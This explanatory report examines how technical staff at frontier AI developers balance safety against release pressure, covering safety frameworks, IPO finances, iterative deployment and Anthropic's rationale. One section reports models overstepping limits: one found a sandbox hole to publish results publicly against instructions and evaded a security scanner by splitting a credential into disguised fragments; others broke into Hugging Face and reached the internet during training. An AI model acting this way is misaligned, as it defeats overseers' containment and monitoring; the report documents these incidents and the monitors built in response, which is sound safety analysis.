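# How technical staff at AI developers weigh safety against deployment pressure

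## Who decides when an AI model is released, and where the pressure comes from

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before one of them releases a new model outside the company, somebody has to judge whether the model is safe enough. Most of the work behind that judgement falls to technical staff, the engineers and researchers who train, test, secure and ship models, including those who manage others. They work under deployment pressure, which is anything that makes a later release worse for the company or its staff, such as a rival's launch, a revenue target or a date promised to investors.

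AI developers have no outside standard that settles whether a model is safe enough to release. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing in autumn 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it regularly makes judgement calls on this question and may fail to spot capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company's examples include help with weapons and with sophisticated cyberattacks.

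Staff who argue publicly about these decisions take four main positions. Some favour releasing models early and learning from how people use them. Others think careful developers must stay at the frontier to influence how anyone builds advanced AI. Some want conditions set in advance that a model must meet before release, and others want the whole field to slow down or stop. One person can hold more than one of these views.

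### From training to release

Development begins with pre-training, in which engineers run a neural network over enormous quantities of text, code and images and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the material well. The pre-training team can delay a launch if it needs a longer run or has to restart a failed one. In post-training, other staff teach the network to follow instructions, often by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that this method began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful to users. Safety work and product work therefore overlap from an early stage.

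Alignment researchers study whether the model pursues what its developers intend. They look for deception or sabotage in its behaviour, and some examine the network's internal workings. Evaluation staff run structured tests of what the model can do, such as whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a computer network. Either group can delay a launch by reporting a bad result or asking for more time. Their tests can miss capabilities. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that some may come to light only after a model is in use.

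When tests reveal a danger, engineers build safeguards, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), limits on who may use certain functions, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the defences. Security staff protect the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Product staff plan the launch and hear from customers, who dislike safeguards that block legitimate work. The result can be a partial release. In early September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and it kept the strongest cyber functions for trusted testers while preparing to release the rest broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

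Employees may already be using the model long before this process ends. Such internal deployment, meaning use inside the company that built the model before or instead of release, is extensive. Anthropic disclosed that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Postponing a release does not stop internal use, which also carries different risks. A public user might misuse a model, but a model used internally could in principle tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge their safety.

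The last step is executive approval. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report, an assessment of the company's models that appears every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Approval from the board and the trust is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that the model adds little to the dangers rivals' models already pose.

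Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties also include approving relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If the company concludes that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis, so outsiders may learn of the risk when the model is already in use.

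Anthropic's written policy gives engineers no veto over a release, but they can present evidence, point out that a safeguard is unfinished, or object. Anthropic commits to showing the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Other developers divide the work and authority differently.

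### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A threshold is the level of capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic, in the first version of its policy, defined a series of increasing capability levels, set protections for each, and promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on such frameworks.

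Two of Anthropic's current thresholds show what the staff have to decide. The lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of employing them, or the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

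To apply the two thresholds, someone has to decide what counts as significant help, and whether automation or a bigger computing budget explains a jump in progress. When Anthropic revised the research threshold in July 2026, it admitted that the threshold had been hard to make measurable. A framework narrows the argument about a release, but it leaves a good deal of judgement to the people who design and interpret the tests.

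Older industries have a more settled routine for managing risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the usual stages: plan, identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them until they are. The criteria for acceptable risk are meant to be set during planning, before anyone has seen the results. The paper concludes that practice at frontier AI developers often departs from these established methods and may even undermine them. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

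### Where the pressure comes from

Rivals release models within days of one another. Anthropic released updated versions of two of its models on the same Tuesday that OpenAI announced Astra was coming, Axios reported. Customers appear to respond quickly to which company is ahead. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November 2026 that his company "wasn't even in the conversation" about AI coding agents earlier in the year. By the third quarter, its annualised revenue had grown 70% in three months, Perez reported in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi attributed this partly to strong competition and partly to Anthropic's own models, some of which users disliked. He also read the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it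 automates AI research, which would mean it has to move fast to stay in business.

Computing costs add to the pressure because they are largely fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching $16.96 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, put the cloud contracts alone at around $450 billion, most of them impossible to cancel. One set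 of agreements, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

These sums don't measure the cost of delaying one model, because Anthropic pays for the chips either way and its older models keep earning money. It also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A delay costs the company the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, plus the revenue from any customers who move elsewhere in the meantime. Outsiders cannot calculate that figure, and few engineers are likely to know it.

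Investors are another source of pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all share awards. The Tech Portal called the offering the largest on record. New shareholders cannot outvote the management. Under the structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors, and the law obliges the company to balance profit against its stated public purpose. But investors can still sell, and a falling share price would matter to a company that needs capital and to employees who own stock. On the day of the listing, before the company had reported any quarterly results to public shareholders, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take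 as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

OpenAI, by contrast, ruled out a listing in 2026 as its chief executive, Sam Altman, drew attention to safety risks, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September. But by November Brockman thought the company would be ready to list in 2027. Its annualised revenue is uncertain. Documents sent to investors put it at about $50 billion, some $20 billion below forecast, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026), whereas press reports in September had put it at nearly $70 billion.

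Customers pressure developers over a model's safeguards as well as its release date. After complaints that its models refused too many legitimate requests, Anthropic said that the September versions would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, Axios reported. The reduction may reflect better classifiers, looser ones, or both, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

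Some commercial incentives favour caution. Delaney and colleagues note that a reputation for safety helps a developer recruit and win customers, and that safety research can prepare it for regulation. A serious accident at any one developer could also lead to a public backlash and new rules for all of them, as Anthropic told investors in a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But nobody sees the accident that a delay prevented, so the benefit of delaying is harder to notice than a missed launch date, which is apparent within days.

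### Professions, safety culture, voice and exit

Experts in other fields have long had to judge danger while their employers wanted to proceed, and some of the terms used to describe such people come from sociology and accident research.

A profession is an occupation, such as medicine or law, that controls entry to its work and holds its members to duties beyond those they owe an employer. The American sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), shifted attention from licences and associations to the work itself. He argued that occupations compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a certain kind of problem, and defend it with abstract knowledge that lets them diagnose, reason about and treat cases. Nobody needs a licence to train or test a frontier model, and no professional body can bar an engineer from practising for approving a dangerous one. Machine-learning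 researchers, security specialists, biologists, lawyers and executives can all still claim jurisdiction over whether a model is safe enough.

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats risk and bad news. The nuclear industry adopted the term after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when investigators examined how people had run the reactor as well as its design. In a strong safety culture, a junior engineer can report an awkward test result and expect a senior person to act on it. Accident researchers call the schedule and cost demands that compete with safety "production pressure". Deployment pressure is the equivalent at AI developers.

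The remaining two terms, voice and exit, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who disagree with an organisation can object from within (voice) or leave (exit). Hirschman saw that a credible threat to leave can make managers listen, but that when the most critical members leave first, the organisation loses their objections. Loyalty keeps people inside for longer, which gives their objections more time to have an effect.

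### What kinds of evidence exist

Companies' many public statements serve several purposes at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both need to persuade investors that they will grow and regulators that they are prudent, so Axios expected their statements to swing between optimism and caution. The website The State of AI pointed out that executives face legal liability for the contents of a prospectus, but not for those of a blog post. That liability also gives lawyers a reason to list every conceivable danger. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's 93 pages show which dangers the company thought it had to disclose, but not how the people who build the models weigh them.

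Leaked documents can reveal arguments a company never meant to publish, but the leaker chooses which ones to release and often has a grievance or a cause. Interviews let staff explain themselves, but those who agree to talk may be unusually worried, unusually proud of their employer or less busy, and anonymous accounts are hard to check. Former employees speak more freely than current ones, though many left because they disagreed. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was well placed to judge the safety work there, but his experience also led him to resign in September 2026. According to The State of AI's summary of a newspaper interview, he described that work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

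Company post-mortems contain technical detail that no outsider could assemble. But the company under criticism usually writes them, and they cover incidents too serious to ignore, so near misses and uneventful launches are rarely documented. Published research has a similar gap. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed only nine as safety evaluation research. They warned that companies may keep such research private for commercial or security reasons, so the number of papers is a poor guide to how much testing goes on.

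None of these sources is a representative survey of technical staff. Such a survey would need a full list of employees, which only the employer has, and a way for staff to respond without the employer being able to trace their answers. A few dozen signatures on an open letter or a dozen interviews can show that some staff hold a view and how they defend it, but not how many of their colleagues share it.

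## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Some technical staff think the safest way to develop AI is to release each model early, watch what people do with it, and apply the lessons to the next one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and its staff have defended it in a series of public statements. The argument has four premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss problems that large numbers of users find.
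2. The harms the current model can do are small enough to correct.
3. Society adapts better to many small steps than to one large one.
4. Revenue from released models pays for safety work.

In its statements, OpenAI argues directly for all of these claims except the one about revenue, which it mentions only briefly. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator thezvi called the company's 2025 version a strong document given its assumptions, but disputed several of them.

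### The evidence for each premise

The best evidence that tests miss problems comes from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), eight OpenAI staff compared the misuse they had feared with the misuse they found. They had designed their rules and detection systems around dangers such as misleading political content and malware. They later stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model, many of them for other purposes, including racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products. The team also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier influence campaigns had relied on people writing long texts, but a pilot study found that the cap hardly affected how often users broke the rules. The team came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater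 risk.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't break down the cases. But it is hard to dismiss as marketing, because two of its authors, Jan Leike and Miles Brundage, later left the company and publicly criticised its approach to safety. The staff also learned a good deal from small trials. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and they studied long texts with a handful of customers. Their experience supports putting a model into use, but it doesn't show that they needed millions of users to learn from it.

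Whether harms are small enough to correct depends on the model. In its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". It hoped to avoid having only one chance to get artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans) right. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said its models had so far been too limited to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but it expected that to change soon. By September 2026 it had placed its model Astra at its "critical" level for cyber capability, so at least for cyberattacks, OpenAI can no longer rely on the model's weakness to keep harms small.

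OpenAI argues that releasing AI in small steps gives people time to experience the technology and governments time to regulate it. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, ties this argument to a view of how AI progresses. Today's models would reveal little about a dangerous AGI that arrived in a sudden jump, but if progress is continuous, developers can learn about each model from the one before it, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, accepted part of this argument when he spoke to Nolan (2025) for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He thought the method worked best when releases were frequent and the changes between them minor, but he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another.

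If each launch prompts rivals to hurry their own, early release gives society less time to adapt than intended. OpenAI's 2023 essay listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. The company has since argued that the world should be able to slow frontier development when society's defences need to catch up. Someone can therefore prefer gradual change and still want a particular release delayed.

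The claim about revenue has the weakest support. OpenAI's closest example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that researchers trained to follow users' intentions. They began the work to make progress on long-term alignment, and customers overwhelmingly preferred the result. This shows that safety research can make money, but not that the money funds more of it. The same eight authors warned that more powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate and align, reducing immediate profit.

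There is also evidence against the claim. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems far more capable than people. According to Nolan, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it never received the computing power. Revenue can pay for safety work, but somebody still has to assign chips to it when product teams want them too.

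### From GPT-2 to the present

OpenAI first released a model in steps in 2019. That February, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version 8% of the size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the paper's authors.

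In May the company adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions over time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. Selected partners received the bigger versions early. When staff decided to release the medium-sized model, they considered how easily people could use it to write coherent text, how soon others might build an equivalent, and what evidence they had of actual use. A large version followed in August and the full model in November.

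While OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 model, its partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, a small difference that made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged that too low to rely on alone. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the precaution worked, that the fear was exaggerated, or that nobody noticed the misuse. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outside researchers had also reproduced the model in whole or in part by then, so OpenAI never fully controlled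 the timetable.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the weights of a larger model each time, and could not withdraw them afterwards. It kept the weights of GPT-3 and let people use the model through its own service, where it could watch for abuse and cut off users. Keeping the weights is a large part of what makes it plausible to correct problems after release. With GPT-3, each new stage meant more users instead of a larger model. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI described releasing systems to "a steadily broadening group of people" and said it had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it.

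In March 2025, OpenAI attributed its caution in releasing GPT-2 in 2019 to a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage, a former employee who had helped plan the release, replied that none of the caution rested on that belief and that the staged release was an early case of iterative deployment. The 2019 announcement supports him on the motive, since it discusses misuse and never mentions a sudden arrival of AGI. But OpenAI didn't set out a sequence of stages until May 2019, so his description fits the year as a whole better than the original decision.

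Brundage's larger worry was the burden of proof. He thought the company's new account of its history implied that staff who raised a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it the company would "just keep shipping".

The method now starts before any outsider has access to the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff contain the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, they test its alignment and monitor it closely. During external deployment, they guard against misuse and misalignment at scale.

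OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a worked example. While employees were using a model that could work on a problem for very long periods, it did things that the company's evaluations had not caught. In one case, its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then submitted the results to a public site. In another, a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later.

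Staff suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. They also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look harmless by itself. When they replayed earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss, but because the users were employees, it supports monitored trials inside the company more directly than early release to the public.

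OpenAI practises iterative deployment but does not release every model. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted. It released GPT-6.2 nearly two months later, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### A launch from the inside

Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025) describes what early release was like for an engineer. French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, after founding a company of his own, and published the post three weeks after leaving. In his first year the staff grew from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000, and by the end of it he had been there longer than about 70% of them. Small groups often started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of the coding agent Codex existed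 before anyone decided to launch it.

The team then built Codex in seven weeks, from the first lines of code to the launch. The team had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights and through most weekends, "because every week counted". Five team members stayed up until 4 a.m. before the launch. Codex produced 630,000 proposed changes to software projects in the next 53 days, according to public figures he cites. A flaw in such a product can reach many users before its developers learn of it.

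Users were meant to hand Codex a task and leave it to work alone in its own environment. French-Owen called that design a bit of a gamble, because the models were good but not great, and admitted that their true capabilities were unclear even to the people building with them. People can cite that uncertainty as a reason either to release early or to wait. French-Owen was proud of the result, and he also praised OpenAI for making its best models widely available instead of reserving them for large customers. Wide access is a reason for early release that has little to do with safety.

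French-Owen thought outsiders underestimated OpenAI's safety work. He wrote that many people were working on it, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, bioweapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Fewer worked on theoretical risks, such as an AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. The practical risks are not all minor or easy to correct, since bioweapons could kill large numbers of people.

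French-Owen added that most of the safety work goes unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it. Lessons that stay inside one company do little to help society adapt, and outsiders cannot check how much the company has learned. His account is one engineer's view of a company where, he says, teams differed widely. He left on good terms and thought he might return. He describes how the team built Codex in seven weeks but not how anyone tested its safety, so readers can infer little about the quality of that testing from the schedule.

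### Harms that cannot be undone, and harms before release

Early release works best when a harm builds up gradually and stops once someone fixes the cause. The total damage is then roughly the harm per day times the number of days until the fix, and good monitoring shortens that delay. The April 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users partly fit this pattern, since OpenAI could withdraw it within days.

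The case for early release depends on harms being correctable, and some are not. If a model gives someone workable instructions for a pathogen, the company can block the next request but cannot take back the first answer. Users may still find dangers that tests miss, but the company would learn of this one only after the damage was done. The case for releasing in small steps is weaker too, because a small technical change can still lead to a catastrophe.

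The model that escaped its sandbox submitted a better training method to a public competition for small language models. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same task. Nobody was hurt, but dangerous knowledge could spread in the same way.

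Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objects even to harms that can be corrected. He told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". An early mistake often hurts people who did not decide to release the model, and some of them never chose to use it.

Harm can also occur before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The case for early release doesn't address this danger, because the harm comes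 from testing or training the model. Neither releasing the models sooner nor withholding them from customers would have prevented these incidents. The risk at that stage depends on how well the company contains and monitors its own work.

### Staged access and its limits

Defenders of iterative deployment reply that a developer can give some people access to a model without releasing it to everyone. In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI accepted that some risks may become unacceptable even relative to the benefits. It suggested limiting models that pose such risks to trusted users or restricted environments, or releasing things the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. The company restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber functions. Staged access meets much of the objection about irreversible harm, since fewer people can do damage while staff are still learning.

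Limiting early access to trusted users reduces what developers learn. These users are selected as the people least likely to misuse a model, so a trial without incidents reveals little about what criminals would do with it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on general-purpose models, concedes that staged release may not reveal every use. The report also warns that if developers choose who gets early access, auditors might fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board make the choice instead.

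In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessments should make it easier to challenge OpenAI's interpretation of its own evidence, though assessing a model is different from deciding who may use it next.

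Developers may also be unable to keep to a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Serious research into a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, according to the same paper. Developers will find it hard to wait that long between stages when their rivals release models within days of one another.

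Staged release also leaves open what evidence developers should need before moving to the next stage. OpenAI went ahead with GPT-2 after finding no strong evidence of misuse. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, that standard would mean expanding access until an attack occurred. In an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman instead argued that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold.

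## The case for building advanced AI in order to influence how it is built

Some technical staff think that if they don't build advanced AI, other companies will. They conclude that people who worry about the dangers should help build it so they can influence how it is built. Anthropic is the company most closely associated with this view. People who hold it may dislike fast releases and still think their employer has to keep up with its rivals.

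### Anthropic's founding rationale

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that a major reason the company exists is to do safety research on the most capable models. The essay argues that the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how any method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models too. Renting access from another developer would not be enough, because researchers need to build a system themselves to study its internal workings or alter its training.

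Anthropic acknowledged that researchers who build powerful models to study them may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that if they are too cautious, the most safety-conscious people will only ever study systems far behind the frontier. The company trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

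The essay also describes three possible futures. In one, existing techniques are largely sufficient to make AI safe. In another, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the most pessimistic, nobody can control systems much more capable than people, and Anthropic's role would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent their development. Signs of this last future might be sudden and hard to spot, so the company says it should act as though this future is possible until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. The founding rationale therefore included a case for stopping, but the essay does not specify what evidence would justify doing so.

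Anthropic has also argued more broadly that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The company calls this strategy a "calculated bet" in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted. A developer that wants to influence the whole industry needs customers, revenue and prestige, so it has to release competitive products, whereas one that only needs strong models to study can stay slightly behind its rivals or keep a model to itself, as Anthropic did in 2022.

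In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the software designer and researcher Andy Matuschak found Anthropic's essay unpersuasive because it does not discuss incentives. He wrote that the founders, investors and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that any claim they would resist it needed a long justification. He also found no explanation of why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

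### What a careful company could change

Holden Karnofsky offered such an account in July 2025 in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic that year. He is not a neutral source, because his wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.

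He thinks a competitive developer can reduce risk in ways that others can't. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. It can attract good recruits by behaving responsibly, and this puts pressure on rivals to improve. It can use its access to powerful models to tell the world what they can do. It can also try out policies that regulators might later require of everyone.

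Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many of the companies in the AI race don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept them for the chance of winning. So he disagrees with the many people worried about AI who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to do so alone. On their view, joining the race makes a company part of the problem. If Anthropic withdrew, Karnofsky expects that its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

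His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that this might have been less true in the past. Around 2019 there were only a couple of serious competitors, and their leaders were far more anxious about advanced AI, so one company's decision to speed up or slow down might have influenced the rest. If Wiblin is right, the argument for taking part in the race now is stronger than the argument for entering it in 2021. Founding another well-funded competitor may have helped create the conditions that now make withdrawal look pointless.

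### What one employee could change

An engineer deciding whether to take a job faces a narrower question than the company does. The company will exist either way, so the engineer's question is how much it matters that they, rather than someone else, fill the post.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he separates whether a company does more good than harm from whether someone should work there. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and he doesn't consider this decisive for whether to work there. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful, and he believes they are right to be there.

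Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and says the company could play an important role in that. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) currently justify the risk of building it. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else will build it anyway. He would support an enforced global halt until scientists understand much better how to build it safely. He says he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake, and that being unable to write publicly the way he wants would be a strong reason to go.

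In an online discussion of whether safety researchers should work at these companies, one commenter made the replacement argument more bluntly, saying that if a careful person turns down a job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it. The commenter added that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a few people who argue persuasively about the danger can shift a whole organisation. The commenter extended this argument to engineers who make models more capable. These engineers may see developments that safety staff do not, and managers may find their concerns harder to dismiss than those of safety staff, whose job is to raise them.

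How easily a company can replace someone depends partly on how the occupation is organised. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) describe managers threatening to replace developers who object to a discriminatory hiring tool. They generalise from conversations with developers who approached them at conferences. They propose a binding professional code like the one in medicine, under which another member of the profession would be very unlikely to agree to do the work. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether such a code would work at AI developers. But it shows that "someone else will do it" describes an occupation without shared rules, and that the occupation could adopt them.

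The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at frontier developers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that few people can build these systems, so their personal beliefs matter a great deal. This scarcity supports the replacement argument because a careful researcher can have unusual influence. But it also weakens the argument, because a researcher's refusal would slow down a company that could not easily find an equally good substitute.

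### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if a careful developer stays out of the field. If it joins, rivals adopt some of its practices and governments write others into law, which cuts the risk by a tenth, or 2 percentage points. But its products also push rivals to move faster.

| Risk added by competition | Total risk if the developer joins | Effect of joining |
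|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 − 2 + 1 = 19% | Helps |
| 3 points | 20 − 2 + 3 = 21% | Harms |

Joining helps when the added risk is smaller than the starting risk multiplied by the fraction that the developer's practices remove. If the starting risk is 40% and the practices remove a tenth of it, they lower the risk by 4 percentage points, so the developer could add 3 points and still reduce the total. But people who think the risk is that high often expect safety techniques to fail. If the practices removed only a hundredth of the 40% risk, they would lower it by 0.4 points, and even a small acceleration would add more risk than that.

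An individual's effect on risk can differ from the company's. Suppose a company adds 3 points of risk and removes 2, for a net increase of 1. An engineer there who builds better safeguards than a replacement would have built still lowers total risk, because the company would operate with or without that engineer. An engineer who speeds up training more than a replacement would have may raise total risk, even at a company that reduces risk overall.

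The dispute over Anthropic therefore depends on how much its practices reduce the risk and how much it adds to the risk by competing with other developers. Nobody has measured either, and doing so would require a comparison with a world in which the company did not exist. Carlsmith tries to imagine that world and feels worse about it than about the real one. But he warns that imagining it has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some would be working on safety for governments, non-profits or other developers, so some of the practices might survive without the company.

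### Practices that rivals copied

Safety frameworks are probably the clearest example of a practice that other developers copied. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. Legislators later built on such documents.

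The order of events suggests that Anthropic had some influence. But the British government had also asked developers for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so other companies might have written them anyway. A company that others imitate can also lower the standard, as Anthropic may have done in 2026 when it rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to pause.

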